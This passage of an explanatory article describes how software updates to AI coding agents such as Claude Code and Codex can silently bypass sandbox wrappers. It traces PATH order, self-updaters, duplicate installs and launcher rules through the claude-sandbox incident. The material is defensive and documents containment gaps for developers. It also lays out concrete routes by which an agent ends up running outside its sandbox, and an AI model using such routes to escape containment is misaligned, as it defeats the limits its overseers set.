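# How software updates can remove the sandbox around an AI coding agent

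## How a coding agent is started and what contains it

An AI coding agent is a program that lets a language model work directly on software. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads and edits the project's files, runs commands such as the project's tests, reads the output, and continues until it finishes or needs an answer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. An agent with this access can also delete a folder or send a password to a stranger, so many developers use containment, which means technical limits on what the agent can read, write, run or reach over the network. A sandbox is a mechanism that provides containment. Either the operating system or a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) enforces it.

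Agents also get new versions, often automatically. Installing one replaces files on the machine, sometimes including files that help put the agent in its sandbox. The agent then starts as usual and looks the same on screen, but the sandbox's limits are gone. An ordinary update can cause this without an attacker because of what happens between typing the agent's name and seeing it run.

### What an agent can do on a developer's machine

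A coding agent's language model usually runs in a data centre, while the program around it, which developers call the harness, runs on the user's laptop. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, describes the Codex harness as managing a conversation between the user and a model in the cloud. When the model outputs a command, the harness runs it on the laptop. The same agent can be used through several interfaces. Anthropic's *Overview* lists the terminal, code editors, a desktop app and the browser for Claude Code.

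By default, Codex runs with the permissions of the person who started it, so a mistake by the model can do anything that person could do. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a Codex customer, lasertiger, put the cost of a single bad session above $10,000. This is one user's unconfirmed complaint, but a program with a server administrator's permissions could do the kind of harm it alleges. The other risk is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page or a file and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user.

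A coding agent can be made to ask for approval before it acts. When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, even ones that only read a file, or switch on a mode with no restrictions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people are asked so often that they keep clicking but stop reading. OpenAI and Anthropic have since added automatic checks in which another model reviews risky actions. In *External sandboxes for coding agents*, Willison (2026) thinks these checks appear to work well, but points out that, unlike a sandbox, they depend on a model judging each action correctly.

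According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), the company now routinely gives its model enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright a year earlier. The article splits the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training makes a failure less likely, and a sandbox limits the damage if the agent is running inside it.

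### From a typed command to a running program

Say a developer named Ana opens a terminal, types `claude` and presses Enter. The shell, the program that reads typed commands, now has to find a file to run. The word `claude` gives no location, so the shell turns to PATH, an ordered list of folders. Ana's might be:

```
/usr/local/bin:/usr/bin:/home/ana/.local/bin
```

The shell looks for a program named `claude` in `/usr/local/bin`, then `/usr/bin`, then the folder under Ana's home directory. It runs the first one it finds and stops searching. It doesn't compare versions or warn about a second match in a later folder. Two programs named `claude` can be on Ana's machine for months, and the one in the later folder won't run until someone removes the first or changes the search order.

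The first match is often a symbolic link, a file that holds only the location of another file. The operating system follows the link to the real program. Links simplify updates because an installer can keep each version of an agent in its own folder and leave one link where the shell will find it. With each update, the installer points that link at the newest version. Ana then types the same word and her PATH hasn't changed, but a different program starts.

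The file at the end of the link may only start another program. Agent Safehouse's *OpenAI Codex CLI* (2026), which examined the Codex code in February 2026, found that the command ran a small JavaScript launcher that only identified the type of machine and started the matching native program. Finding out what `codex` starts therefore requires following the whole launch path, which is the chain from the typed command through PATH, links and launchers to the program that finally runs.

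A shell shortcut named `claude` takes precedence over any program on PATH, and typing a program's full location skips the search altogether. Some shells cache the location where they last found a program, so a terminal that has been open for hours can run a different copy of the program from a new one. Code editors and scheduled jobs may also use a different PATH from the terminal's. One machine can therefore have several ways to launch what its owner thinks of as one agent.

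PATH order provides a convenient way to add a sandbox. A wrapper is a small program that has the same command name as the agent and starts the real agent inside a sandbox. One wrapper, claude-sandbox, is a set of short shell scripts for Claude Code, and its *Architecture* documents the whole launch. The wrapper sits at `/usr/local/bin/claude`, first on PATH, so when Ana types `claude`, the shell finds the wrapper. The wrapper reads its settings, assembles the list of files and folders the agent may see, and starts the real program within those limits. It also sets a marker so that if the agent later calls `claude` from inside the sandbox, the wrapper won't try to build a second one.

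Anthropic's installer puts the real program at `~/.local/bin/claude` (`~` is the user's home folder) and edits the shell's start-up file to put that folder at the front of PATH. The shell would then find the real program before the wrapper, so claude-sandbox's installer moves the real program to a folder that isn't on PATH. The edit remains, but the folder it points to no longer contains `claude`.

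PATH order affects only programs that use PATH to find other programs. OpenAI's first Windows prototype put a folder of dummy programs first on PATH so that attempts to use the remote-login tool SSH would reach a dummy and fail. Wiesen calls that prototype's network limits advisory, since a program could ignore PATH or open a connection by itself, and OpenAI replaced them with firewall rules. A wrapper like claude-sandbox uses a sandbox that the operating system enforces, but whether Ana's command starts the agent inside it depends on which file comes first on PATH.

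### Three places for containment

Developers put the sandbox around each command the agent runs, around the whole agent, or on a separate machine that the agent sends its commands to.

Codex takes the per-command approach. In *Inside the Codex sandbox*, Bolin (2026) explains that running commands on the user's computer is one of the things Codex does most, and that it is risky. OpenAI wanted Codex to work in the developer's existing environment while letting the user limit its access to files and the network. Bolin describes the sandbox as a layer of defence in addition to the model's training.

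The harness runs as an ordinary program, but the operating system starts each command the model issues with reduced permissions. Every process that command starts inherits the restrictions. If a test script launches Python and Python launches the version-control tool Git, the restrictions apply to all three. In the default mode for local work, commands can read files almost anywhere but write only within the workspace, the folder where the developer started Codex. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* adds that network access stays off in this mode unless the user turns it on. When a task needs more access, Codex requests approval. In a stricter mode, Codex can only inspect files until someone approves more. A third mode, `danger-full-access`, removes the sandbox.

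What does the enforcing differs by system, as OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains:

- On macOS it is Seatbelt, a sandboxing framework that comes with the operating system. Codex generates a file of rules, and macOS applies them to the command.
- On Linux it is bubblewrap, a small separate program, with the command name `bwrap`, that starts another program with a restricted view of the files and devices on the machine. Codex uses the first `bwrap` it finds on PATH, so the sandbox depends on the same kind of search that found the agent.

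Windows had no ready-made sandbox that suited Codex. Microsoft's Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual desktop, but Codex needs to work on the developer's actual files. Wiesen's team eventually had Codex create two user accounts on the machine. The firewall blocks one of them from the network. A small helper program runs the agent's commands under one of these accounts.

These mechanisms change between versions. In *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, Willison (November 2025) found that Codex on Linux used two kernel features, Landlock for files and seccomp for the network. OpenAI now tells Linux users to install bubblewrap first. An update to the agent can therefore change what the machine must have for the sandbox to work.

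Claude Code has a similar sandbox, also built on Seatbelt and bubblewrap, but it covers less. It is off by default and unavailable on native Windows. When turned on, it covers shell commands and any processes they start, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. It doesn't cover the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files, which have separate permission rules, or the helper programs that users attach to the agent. By default, sandboxed commands can still read most of the machine, including files that hold login keys, which makes the default network limits more important. Anthropic argued in 2025 that file and network limits only work together, because a hijacked agent could use an open network to send those keys out, or use unrestricted file access to escape the sandbox and reach the network.

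Anthropic recommends that developers who want everything behind one boundary run the Claude Code process itself in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's own sandboxing tool. A container is a package of software that runs apart from the rest of the system but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. Docker, which makes container software, now sells a stronger version for agents that uses microVMs, small virtual machines that each have their own kernel. Sekaran and Selajev's *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers*, published on Docker's own blog, makes this difference central to its case for the product. Anthropic also runs whole Claude Code sessions in sandboxes on its servers, so that the agent never touches the developer's laptop.

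claude-sandbox belongs in this second group too. It uses bubblewrap, as Codex does, but wraps the entire agent. Inside, the file system is read-only and the home folder appears empty apart from a short list of things Claude Code needs. The project folder stays writable and the internet stays open, while the organisation's internal network is out of reach by default. The agent's file-editing tools, which Claude Code's own sandbox leaves out, are subject to these limits like everything else.

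The third option is to run the agent normally but execute its commands elsewhere. In Willison's "external sandboxes", the agent runs on a Mac and sends its commands to a Linux virtual machine, which can be on the same computer.

An update can affect each arrangement differently. A per-command sandbox is part of the agent, so a new copy includes the sandbox code however it is launched. The sandbox can still fail because of its settings or the operating system components it needs. A wrapper such as claude-sandbox is separate from the agent, so a new copy of Claude Code does not include it. With an external sandbox, the agent must start with the right options; otherwise it runs commands on the local machine, as it normally does.

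### How new versions arrive

Agents get updated in roughly four ways, and they differ in who starts the update and where the new files go.

A self-updater is the part of an agent that downloads and installs new versions of the agent. It typically runs in the background with the user's permissions, so it can write to any folder the user can, including the one under Ana's home directory. It puts files where the vendor's installer would put them. It cannot detect that Ana, or a script she ran in March, moved the program somewhere else.

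A package manager, such as npm for JavaScript software or Homebrew on the Mac, installs and updates many programs from a catalogue. It keeps its own records of what it has installed and its own folder for commands, which has its own position on PATH. Updates usually happen when someone requests them, though a single request may update everything.

Code editors often update their extensions automatically. An agent's extension can include its own copy of the agent, which the editor starts by its full path. Because the editor doesn't search PATH, a wrapper that relies on being the first match there never runs.

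The last way is to rebuild an image, the saved template from which a container or virtual machine starts. In *Docker Sandboxes Kits*, Bisi (2026) installed Command Code, an agent for which Docker offers no ready template, into an image and ran that image in a microVM. To update an agent like this, someone builds a new image with the newer version and starts from that. The microVM is the boundary, so replacing the agent's files inside it does not remove the boundary.

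One machine can have several copies of the agent at once, such as one from npm, one from the vendor's installer and one inside an editor. A wrapper covers only the launches that pass through it. Its author has to give it a name and location on the launch path, and the updater may write to that same path because the vendor originally put the agent there. If the program is missing from its usual folder, the updater is designed to put it back. On at least one machine running claude-sandbox, this switched the sandbox off for days without anyone noticing.

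## How a self-update bypassed a working sandbox

The main record of those days is claude-sandbox's *The integrity guard*, where the project's maintainer explains how an ordinary update bypassed a working sandbox. A separate design note gives the dates.

The maintainer built claude-sandbox for development containers, which hold a project's tools and let a code editor such as VS Code work inside them much as it would on the laptop itself. The container already keeps an agent away from most of the laptop, but developers bring in credentials such as GitHub tokens and access to their SSH keys. claude-sandbox adds a second boundary inside the container to keep the agent away from those credentials. When that boundary failed, Claude Code was still in the container but could reach any credentials there.

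### Moving the real program off PATH

The maintainer's first problem was that the installer edited PATH. By the maintainer's account, the edit put Anthropic's folder, `~/.local/bin`, ahead of the wrapper's, `/usr/local/bin`, so Claude Code would run without a sandbox in any terminal Ana opened after installing. The maintainer calls this a sandbox escape in claude-sandbox's *Relocate the real Claude binary off PATH so the shadow always wins* (2026), a decision record dated 12 May, although neither Ana nor the agent would have been trying to escape.

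The maintainer moved the real program to `/usr/libexec/claude-sandbox/`, a folder the shell doesn't search, so the wrapper was the only `claude` the shell could find. Putting `/usr/local/bin` back at the front of PATH would have left two programs named `claude` there, and the sandbox would have depended on which one the shell found first.

After the move, the wrapper had to make the program appear at `~/.local/bin/claude` inside the sandbox, because Claude Code checks that it is where Anthropic's installer normally puts it. Outside the sandbox, that location stays empty. The maintainer was willing to drop this arrangement if Anthropic added an installer option that left PATH unchanged, as long as typing `claude` still couldn't bypass the wrapper.

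The wrapper, which the project calls the "shadow", did always take precedence right after an installation. The project's automated tests cover the move, but they test only claude-sandbox's own scripts, so they could not catch a change that Anthropic's self-updater made later on a user's machine.

### What the self-updater put back

Claude Code checks for a new version when it starts and periodically while it runs. According to Anthropic, updates install in the background and take effect the next time the user starts the program. On macOS and Linux, `~/.local/bin/claude` is normally a symbolic link to one of the versions in `~/.local/share/claude/versions/`. claude-sandbox had removed that link, but the self-updater recreated it with every new version.

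Suppose that Ana's PATH, with Anthropic's folder at the front, is now:

```
/home/ana/.local/bin:/usr/local/bin:/usr/bin
```

The same search then gives different results at three points in the story:

| Where the shell looks, in order | After setup | After the update | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana/.local/bin` | no `claude` | **the real program** | no `claude` |
| `/usr/local/bin` | **the wrapper** | the wrapper, never reached | **the wrapper** |
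| `/usr/bin` | not reached | not reached | not reached |
| What Ana gets | Claude Code in the sandbox | Claude Code without the sandbox | Claude Code in the sandbox |

After setup, the shell finds nothing in the first folder, so it moves on to the second and starts the wrapper, which starts the real program from a folder that isn't on PATH. After the update, the shell finds a match in the first folder and stops searching. The wrapper no longer runs, even though it is intact and its settings are correct.

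If `/usr/local/bin` had come first in Ana's PATH, the update would not have bypassed the sandbox, which is why the maintainer describes the bypass as depending on PATH order. Two colleagues with the same software versions could get different results, as could two terminals on one machine if one had cached the wrapper's location.

The maintainer also calls the failure "self-entrenching". Deleting the extra program by hand would have helped only until the next release, and Anthropic's changelog (2026) lists at least 17 releases from 12 to 31 May. An unconfined copy also runs its self-updater with access to Ana's real home folder, so each session could set up the next unconfined session.

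The maintainer doesn't identify the process that installed the update. In the design that claude-sandbox now documents, a session inside the sandbox gets a temporary home folder, which disappears when the session ends along with any new version that Claude Code downloads there. An update from inside should not have left a program in the real home folder. Perhaps a copy that someone had started without the wrapper installed it, or perhaps the wrapper was less strict at the time.

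### Why the session looked normal

Ana is using Anthropic's program with or without the wrapper, so the screen is the same. She would also be logged in as usual either way, because the sandbox lets Claude Code use the files that hold its login and settings. At most, she might have noticed a newer version number, which is expected after an update.

From inside a session, the program's location didn't show whether it was sandboxed. Because of the adjustment made in May, a sandboxed Claude Code appears to be at `~/.local/bin/claude`, which is where the unconfined program actually was after the update. If Ana had asked the agent for its location, she would have received the same answer in both cases. Checking `/usr/local/bin` for the wrapper wouldn't have helped either, since it was still there.

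People mostly notice a sandbox when it blocks something. Few investigate when the sandbox is gone and commands that used to fail start to work. The self-updater reported no error because the update had succeeded. Claude Code's warnings about a missing or broken `claude` command, which Anthropic moved from start-up to the diagnostic screens on 7 July, did not apply because Ana's command still worked.

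The unconfined copy of the agent had access to the developer's real environment, files and Git configuration. The wrapper normally passes on only a short list of environment variables, where developers often keep tokens, and hides the configuration files in the home folder. It also gives Git a small configuration, generated at each launch from the developer's name and email address. Someone could have discovered the difference only by testing for a restriction they had no reason to doubt.

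### The fix of 14 June

The maintainer's next fix, on 14 June, addressed the self-updater. The claude-sandbox installer now turns off automatic updates through Claude Code's managed settings, which override a user's own settings. The maintainer also added two hooks, which are scripts that Claude Code runs at set points. One warns at start-up if the session is unconfined. The other checks each prompt and, by default, blocks it if the session is unconfined.

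With the self-updater off, nothing re-creates the file in the background, but a copy that an earlier update left on PATH stays there. To take it off PATH, the user has to run claude-sandbox's installer again, which moves the current program and puts the wrapper back. According to claude-sandbox's *What's installed*, projects typically run the installer whenever they create a container, so a rebuilt container gets the intended layout automatically.

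Users now have to update Claude Code deliberately. According to the maintainer's account of the incident, the installer downloads Claude Code again, but in claude-sandbox's upgrade instructions the same command is described as restoring the wrapper without a new download. Anyone using it to get a newer version would need to compare the version numbers before and after.

The May change moved a file that belonged to another program's update routine. The change worked until that routine next ran. The June fix stopped the routine from running automatically, but a person can still start an update by hand.

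### One maintainer's report

Everything known about the incident comes from the maintainer of the software that failed. The maintainer says only that it lasted "for days", and doesn't give the date of the update, the version of Claude Code, the number of machines, or how the problem was discovered. The design note suggests that the incident happened between the two fixes, a period of 33 days.

The maintainer reports no harm, such as a stolen token or a damaged file, but also doesn't mention looking for any. An unconfined session is not harmful in itself, but during those days a mistake by the model or a successful prompt injection could have done more damage than the developer had planned for.

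The account is still credible. A maintainer has little to gain by inventing a failure in their own project, and the June changes are what such a failure would require. The mechanism also fits Anthropic's documentation, in which the self-updater maintains a file at exactly this location. A month after the fix, Anthropic acknowledged a closely related bug at the same location.

### When Anthropic changed the self-updater

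Some users had put their own script or link at `~/.local/bin/claude` in place of Anthropic's, which Anthropic calls a custom launcher. A custom launcher may only choose a version or set some options, but it can also be a wrapper that starts a sandbox.

Until July 2026, the self-updater replaced such a launcher with Anthropic's own link at every update. The release notes for version 2.1.207, reposted as *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.207*, list this bug as fixed and say that the `/doctor` command now reports when something other than the self-updater manages the launcher. The web changelog dates the release to 11 July, and Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (2026), an outside summary from the same day, also includes the fix.

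For a while, neither obvious place for a wrapper was safe from updates. The self-updater overwrote a wrapper at `~/.local/bin/claude`, and it could bypass one in `/usr/local/bin` by putting the real program earlier in `PATH`. The July fix addressed the first problem, but the second isn't in the release notes.

Anthropic's *Advanced setup* page had no rule about custom launchers on 7 July. By September it had one, along with a sentence about the earlier behaviour. That sentence was gone in October, but the rule remained. According to the October version, if a user replaces the launcher with their own script or link, both automatic and manual updates leave it in place. New versions are still added to the `versions` folder, and the user's launcher determines which one runs. Claude Code keeps every old version because it cannot determine which one the launcher needs.

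This protects the wrapper but gives its author more to maintain. A script that names a specific version keeps starting that version after newer ones arrive, including any with security fixes. Old versions also pile up on the disk until the user deletes them.

On 14 July, three days after the launcher fix, Anthropic added a setting for companies that require their own launcher. Claude Code can start more copies of itself to work in the background, and this setting makes its agent view and background service start them through the company's wrapper. The setting doesn't change which program the shell finds when Ana types `claude`.

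### The installer and PATH

The maintainer's account and Anthropic's later documentation differ on whether the installer edits PATH. In May, the maintainer wrote that the installer put `~/.local/bin` first in the shell's start-up file. By late October, Anthropic told users that the installer checks whether the folder is on PATH and, if it isn't, prints the fix but "doesn't change PATH itself".

Both can be right if Anthropic changed the installer in between, but it is unclear when it did so. Anthropic's *排查安装和登录问题*, the Chinese edition of the troubleshooting page, already listed the "not in your PATH" message in late July, with instructions to add the folder manually. Neither the release notes for version 2.1.207 nor the changelog's July entries mention a change in how the installer handles PATH.

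For someone who uses a wrapper, the October behaviour is an improvement, though a limited one. If `~/.local/bin` isn't on PATH, a program that the self-updater puts there does no harm, because the shell never looks in that folder. But the installer's printed advice is to add it. The line that people usually copy for this, which codenote's *Migrating Claude Code from npm Global Install to Native Install* recommends, is:

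```
export PATH="$HOME/.local/bin:$PATH"
```

This advice puts the folder first, so a user who follows it ends up with the same search order that the maintainer attributed to the installer. Other tools also use the folder, including the Python tool uv, which claude-sandbox makes available from there, so a developer may have had the folder on PATH before installing Claude Code. If an earlier installer edited the start-up file, a more cautious installer doesn't by itself remove the added line.

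### Which setups the launcher rule covers

Anthropic's rule applies to one file, `~/.local/bin/claude`, on macOS and Linux. On 24 November, Anthropic still promised to leave "your own script or symlink" in place, but by 1 December it had rewritten the promise to mention only a script.

| Setup | Wording in October and on 24 November | Wording on 1 December |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own script at `~/.local/bin/claude` | updates leave it in place | updates leave it in place |
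| The user's own link at `~/.local/bin/claude` | updates leave it in place | no promise |
| A wrapper in another folder on PATH | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| A shell shortcut named `claude` | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Any custom launcher on Windows | not mentioned | not mentioned |

Anthropic gives no reason for dropping links from the promise. On the new page, users return to the standard launcher by replacing their script with a link to an installed version, so Anthropic now treats that kind of link as its own launcher. Anthropic doesn't say what happens to a link that points to a wrapper. The new wording doesn't prove that the program's behaviour changed, but a user with such a link no longer has a written assurance.

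The same page could also lead someone to remove a working sandbox. `claude doctor` reports any launcher that Anthropic's installer didn't create, and the last step in the instructions for restoring the standard launcher is to check that this warning is gone. If the launcher is a sandbox wrapper, the warning is normal and should stay. Anthropic does point out that the steps overwrite the custom launcher, and suggests copying it first.

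claude-sandbox's own layout is the third row of the table. Its wrapper is in `/usr/local/bin`, and it keeps `~/.local/bin/claude` empty, so there is no custom launcher at the protected location for an update to preserve. In October and November, Anthropic even documented an empty location as the way to get its own launcher back: remove the file, then run `claude update`. claude-sandbox's setup had already done the first half of that.

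Those instructions concerned an update the user starts by hand. Anthropic didn't specify whether a background update would also fill the empty location, and the December page no longer discusses the case. The maintainer's experience suggests that background updates did fill it before version 2.1.207. Users of claude-sandbox can't count on the July fix to prevent a repeat, so they still depend on the self-updater staying off.

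## Package managers, duplicate copies and contested command names

In the claude-sandbox incident, the self-updater created the extra copy of the agent. Many machines already have one because their owners installed the agent twice by different methods.

Vendors make duplicate copies likely by changing how their agents are installed. Beckett (2026), who maintains a program for installing and updating coding agents, had not expected them to keep making such changes. Claude Code began as an npm package and later got its own installer. In Beckett's setup, Cursor, an AI code editor with a command-line agent, moved from an install script to a direct download. If Ana installed Claude Code from npm in 2025 and followed the current instructions on the same laptop in 2026, she may well have two copies.

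### Where a `claude` program can come from

Anthropic documents quite a few possible copies:

| Copy of Claude Code | Where it is | How it gets new versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own installer | `~/.local/bin/claude` | updates itself in the background |
| Global npm package | npm's folder | updates itself, if it can write to that folder |
| Older local npm install | `~/.claude/local/` | a leftover from older versions |
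| Homebrew or WinGet | the package manager's folder | the user upgrades it, or opts in to background upgrades |
| apt, dnf or apk on Linux | system folders | normal system upgrades |
| VS Code extension | inside the extension's folder | comes with the extension |
| Desktop app | inside the app | comes with the app |

The extension's copy serves only the editor's chat panel, so a developer can have Claude Code in the editor and still get "command not found" in a terminal. The desktop app also contains a copy, according to Anthropic's *Desktop changelog* (2026). On Windows, older versions of that app could register a `Claude.exe` in a folder that came before Claude Code's on PATH. Windows ignores case in file names, so typing `claude` opened the desktop app instead of Claude Code. Updating the desktop app fixes this.

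nvm, a tool for switching between versions of Node.js, keeps a separate set of global npm packages for each version, so switching versions can change which agents are on PATH. Under WSL, which runs Linux inside Windows, the Linux shell also searches the Windows PATH by default, so commands in a Linux terminal can run Windows programs.

Anthropic's advice is to list every `claude` on PATH, keep one and remove the rest. It recommends keeping the copy from its own installer.

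### When the update goes to the wrong copy

When a machine has two copies of a tool, an update can succeed on one while the shell keeps running the other. A user of Sprites, hosted Linux machines from the cloud company Fly.io, reported this in *Can't update Codex on Sprite*. The machine had Codex 0.118.0 in `.local/bin`, but npm installed the new version in another folder, and the shell kept finding the old one. *Cannot upgrade CLI* describes the same problem with Shopify's command-line tool, which isn't an AI agent. There, npm updated the copy that belonged to one version of Node.js, while the shell ran a Homebrew copy that came earlier on PATH.

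An update like this leaves a sandbox wrapper working, but a later attempt to fix the duplicate copies might bypass or delete it. In the Fly.io thread, the suggested fixes were to change PATH so that it led to the new copy, or to delete the old one. Both make sense if the first match on PATH is an outdated program, but if it is a sandbox wrapper, the agent would then start without its sandbox. Anthropic's advice to keep only one copy has the same weakness, because a list of matching files on PATH doesn't show which of them is a wrapper.

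Some tools warn about the layout that a wrapper needs. amplihack's *Install/update PATH conflict reference* describes a check on the commands of amplihack, a toolkit for coding agents. The installer warns the user if a copy in `/usr/local/bin` comes before one in `~/.local/bin` on the `PATH`, and names the `~/.local/bin` copy as preferred. This helps people find stale programs, but a similar check for `claude` would report a working claude-sandbox setup as a fault, because its wrapper is in `/usr/local/bin` and has to come first.

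Removing a program can also bring a forgotten copy into use. If Claude Code still starts after someone uninstalls it, Anthropic tells them to look for a second installation or an old alias (a shell shortcut).

A failed update on Windows can have the same effect. Claude Code renames the existing `claude.exe` as a backup, then moves the new version into its place. If that move fails and the program can't restore the backup, the folder no longer has a `claude.exe`. Ana would normally get an error, but if there were another copy further along her PATH, that copy would start. It might be much older, and she might not have set it up to run in a sandbox.

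### The Homebrew notice of October 2025

For a time, installing Claude Code through a package manager could lead to a second copy. In October 2025, Anthropic warned on its setup page that a Homebrew installation would "auto-update outside of the brew directory" unless the user turned off automatic updates.

A self-updater that writes outside Homebrew's folder doesn't change Homebrew's files or records, so Homebrew would go on reporting the old version, and uninstalling through Homebrew would leave the newer copy behind. The order of directories in Ana's PATH would decide which copy ran. The notice didn't include the new copy's install location.

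The same page told npm users that Anthropic might automatically switch some of them to another installation method, so even someone who had installed the program only once could not be sure how it was now installed. The page advised them to run `claude doctor` to see which method they had.

Anthropic has since turned off automatic updates by default for copies installed through Homebrew, WinGet, apt, dnf and apk. Homebrew and WinGet users can opt in by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_PACKAGE_MANAGER_AUTO_UPDATE` to 1, which makes Claude Code run the package manager's own upgrade command. Because the package manager installs the new version, its records stay correct and the shell still finds a wrapper in an earlier PATH folder first. Users of apt, dnf and apk still have to upgrade manually because the command needs administrator rights.

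This works better for anyone with a wrapper, as long as the package manager's copy is the only one installed. Copies from npm and from Anthropic's installer still update themselves, so one left over from an earlier setup can keep updating in the background.

### Lost aliases and edited start-up files

Some developers use an alias instead of a wrapper on PATH. The alias works only while it remains in the shell's start-up file, which installers also edit.

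In *Claude code modified my .bashrc without asking*, a July 2025 thread on the forum Hacker News, antocuni (2025) complained about a change to the start-up file of the Bash shell and blamed the installation process, not the AI model. A commenter replied that the same thing had happened to them and that their alias "kept getting removed". The commenter had switched to a script named `c` in a folder of their own.

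This is one person's account, and the commenter didn't describe the alias or show what had removed it. Anthropic's documentation makes the account somewhat more plausible. Older installers could leave a `claude` alias behind, and `claude update` and `claude doctor` now scan start-up files for outdated aliases, though Anthropic doesn't say that the scan deletes anything.

If Ana's sandbox depended on an alias named `claude` and something removed that alias, her next terminal would search PATH and run the first `claude` it found. Choosing another name, as the commenter did, avoids the conflict with the installer, but Ana would then have to remember never to type `claude`.

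Other tools can also change the search order. In *Defending Your .zshrc From Rogue Agents* (saintmalik), a developer reports that Google's AI code editor Antigravity kept adding its own folder to the front of PATH. The added line has a comment naming Antigravity, which supports the claim. The developer also blames an AI tool for a missing alias, but the only evidence is that the alias was gone.

People can easily blame the wrong program for such changes. A Cursor user reported *16 lines appended to .bashrc on macOS when Cursor is started*, all of them adding `~/.local/bin` to PATH. Someone apparently on Cursor's staff replied that the user's own start-up file probably contained a command that added another line whenever a shell opened. Another person had found such a command in their own file.

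Several vendors use `~/.local/bin`. In September 2025, Cursor's command-line installer told users to add this folder to PATH, according to the complaint *Silly installation of CLI on MacOS. "fix" included*. Suppose Ana has an old, unused copy of Claude Code there. If she follows Cursor's instruction and puts the folder first in PATH, typing `claude` will start that copy instead of her wrapper, even though Claude Code hasn't changed.

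### The dispute over `code`

An update can also take over a command that belongs to a different product. Cursor is based on VS Code, whose `code` command opens the editor from a terminal. In an undated forum post, *Please stop overwriting the `code` CLI*, a user of both editors writes that every Cursor update replaces `code` without notice, even after they have manually pointed it back to VS Code. They ask Cursor to stop doing this by default or add a setting to control it, and refer to earlier threads about the same behaviour.

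A second undated post, *`code .` alias switches to use cursor when VSCode updates*, describes a similar switch under WSL. The poster had stopped `code` from opening Cursor, but the command opened Cursor again after what looked like a VS Code update. The poster's log shows that the new files went into a folder named `.cursor-server`, so the update may have been Cursor's.

Both people got the wrong editor when they ran `code`, but neither lost a sandbox. Their complaints are relevant because they show a command being reassigned after a user had deliberately chosen what it would run. The conflict also differs from the one at claude-sandbox, where Anthropic's self-updater restored Anthropic's own command. If an update to one editor can replace the command for another, anyone who writes a wrapper for an agent has to consider updates to other software as well as to the agent.

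### How Debian keeps a local override

Linux distributions dealt with this problem long before AI agents existed. Debian and its relatives, such as Ubuntu, install software with a program called dpkg, which records the files that belong to each package. An administrator who wants to replace a packaged program with a local one can register a diversion:

```
sudo dpkg-divert --local --rename \
  --divert /usr/bin/tool.distrib --add /usr/bin/tool
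```

A dpkg diversion moves the packaged program from `tool` to `tool.distrib` and records the change. The administrator can then put a script at `/usr/bin/tool` that starts the original from its new location. At the next upgrade, dpkg checks its list of diversions and writes the new version to `tool.distrib`, leaving the local script in place.

Debian's alternatives system manages commands that several programs can provide. The command `editor`, for example, links to an entry in `/etc/alternatives`, which links to the chosen text editor. Each package registers its program with a priority, and by default the system chooses the one with the highest priority. If the administrator chooses another, the system switches to manual mode, and later upgrades keep that choice as long as the chosen program is still installed.

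Both methods work only with software that uses them. A diversion is an entry in dpkg's records, and Linux doesn't stop other programs from ignoring it. Claude Code's self-updater doesn't use dpkg and writes to Ana's home folder, where dpkg manages nothing. Even if Ana's administrator diverted a packaged `claude` correctly, a self-updated copy in `~/.local/bin` would still start if that folder came first on her PATH. The diversion would remain in place but have no effect on which copy started, much like claude-sandbox's wrapper after the update.

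A dpkg diversion can protect a wrapper around Anthropic's apt package, because apt uses dpkg to install each new version. Again, this works only if there is no second copy. Running `claude install` adds one from Anthropic's own installer, even when background updates are turned off. Anthropic's July 2026 rule for custom launchers resembles a diversion, but it covers only one file.

Package managers aren't always safe either. Packages can include scripts that dpkg runs with administrator rights, and these scripts can delete files directly. In *Bug*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that each update to Antigravity's package deletes the files the system uses to download and verify VS Code. The user traces this to a clean-up script inherited from VS Code, in which Google hadn't changed all the names. VS Code would still open, but the system would no longer find updates for it.

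### Codex, Gemini CLI and Copilot

According to *Install and Update Codex CLI* (Crosley, 2026), OpenAI's installer for Codex checks for existing copies from Homebrew and the JavaScript package managers npm and Bun. If it finds one, it warns that "PATH order decides which one runs" and offers to uninstall the other copy. The check misses Homebrew copies on Linux, but users can run `codex doctor` to find out whether one copy is hiding another.

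Codex's installer puts a link in `~/.local/bin`, the folder Claude Code also uses. If that folder isn't on PATH, or the installer finds a competing copy, it adds a block to the shell's start-up file. The command it prints for the current terminal puts the folder first on PATH. A wrapper named `codex` in `/usr/local/bin` could therefore lose precedence, much as claude-sandbox's wrapper did, although there are no known reports of this. An unexpected copy of Codex would still include its per-command sandbox, but an old copy would have an old version of that sandbox.

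Codex normally waits for the user to run `codex update`, which detects how the user installed it and runs the matching upgrade. Since version 0.157.0, released in September 2026, Codex has also started a background server by default for eligible interactive sessions. If the installation follows the latest release, the server checks for updates five minutes after it starts and then every hour.

On new installations, the server has its own copy of the program, and its updates don't change the `codex` command. If the server first started from an older script installation, it may share a copy with that command. An hourly check can then change the version Ana runs when she types `codex`. This wouldn't by itself bypass a wrapper in an earlier PATH folder, because the link on PATH stays in the same place.

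The same kind of conflict could arise with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. Google's *Gemini CLI installation, execution, and releases* lists npm, Homebrew and MacPorts, another package manager for the Mac, as ways to install it. The agent's code turns on automatic updates by default, but Nixpkgs, a community collection of software packages, turns them off in its versions of both Gemini CLI and Claude Code.

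No known public report describes an update to Gemini CLI or GitHub's Copilot CLI bypassing a wrapper. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since the Claude Code case is public only because a maintainer noticed it and wrote it down.

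## Updates that leave the sandbox configured but not in force

In the failures so far, Ana's command started a copy of the agent that her wrapper didn't cover. An update can also weaken containment when the command starts the program she intended. Her settings file still has the sandbox enabled and nothing on the launch path has moved, but after the update the sandbox doesn't run, or it restricts less than it did before.

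This mostly affects sandboxes that are built into an agent, because they depend on its settings and on parts of the operating system.

### When a required program is missing

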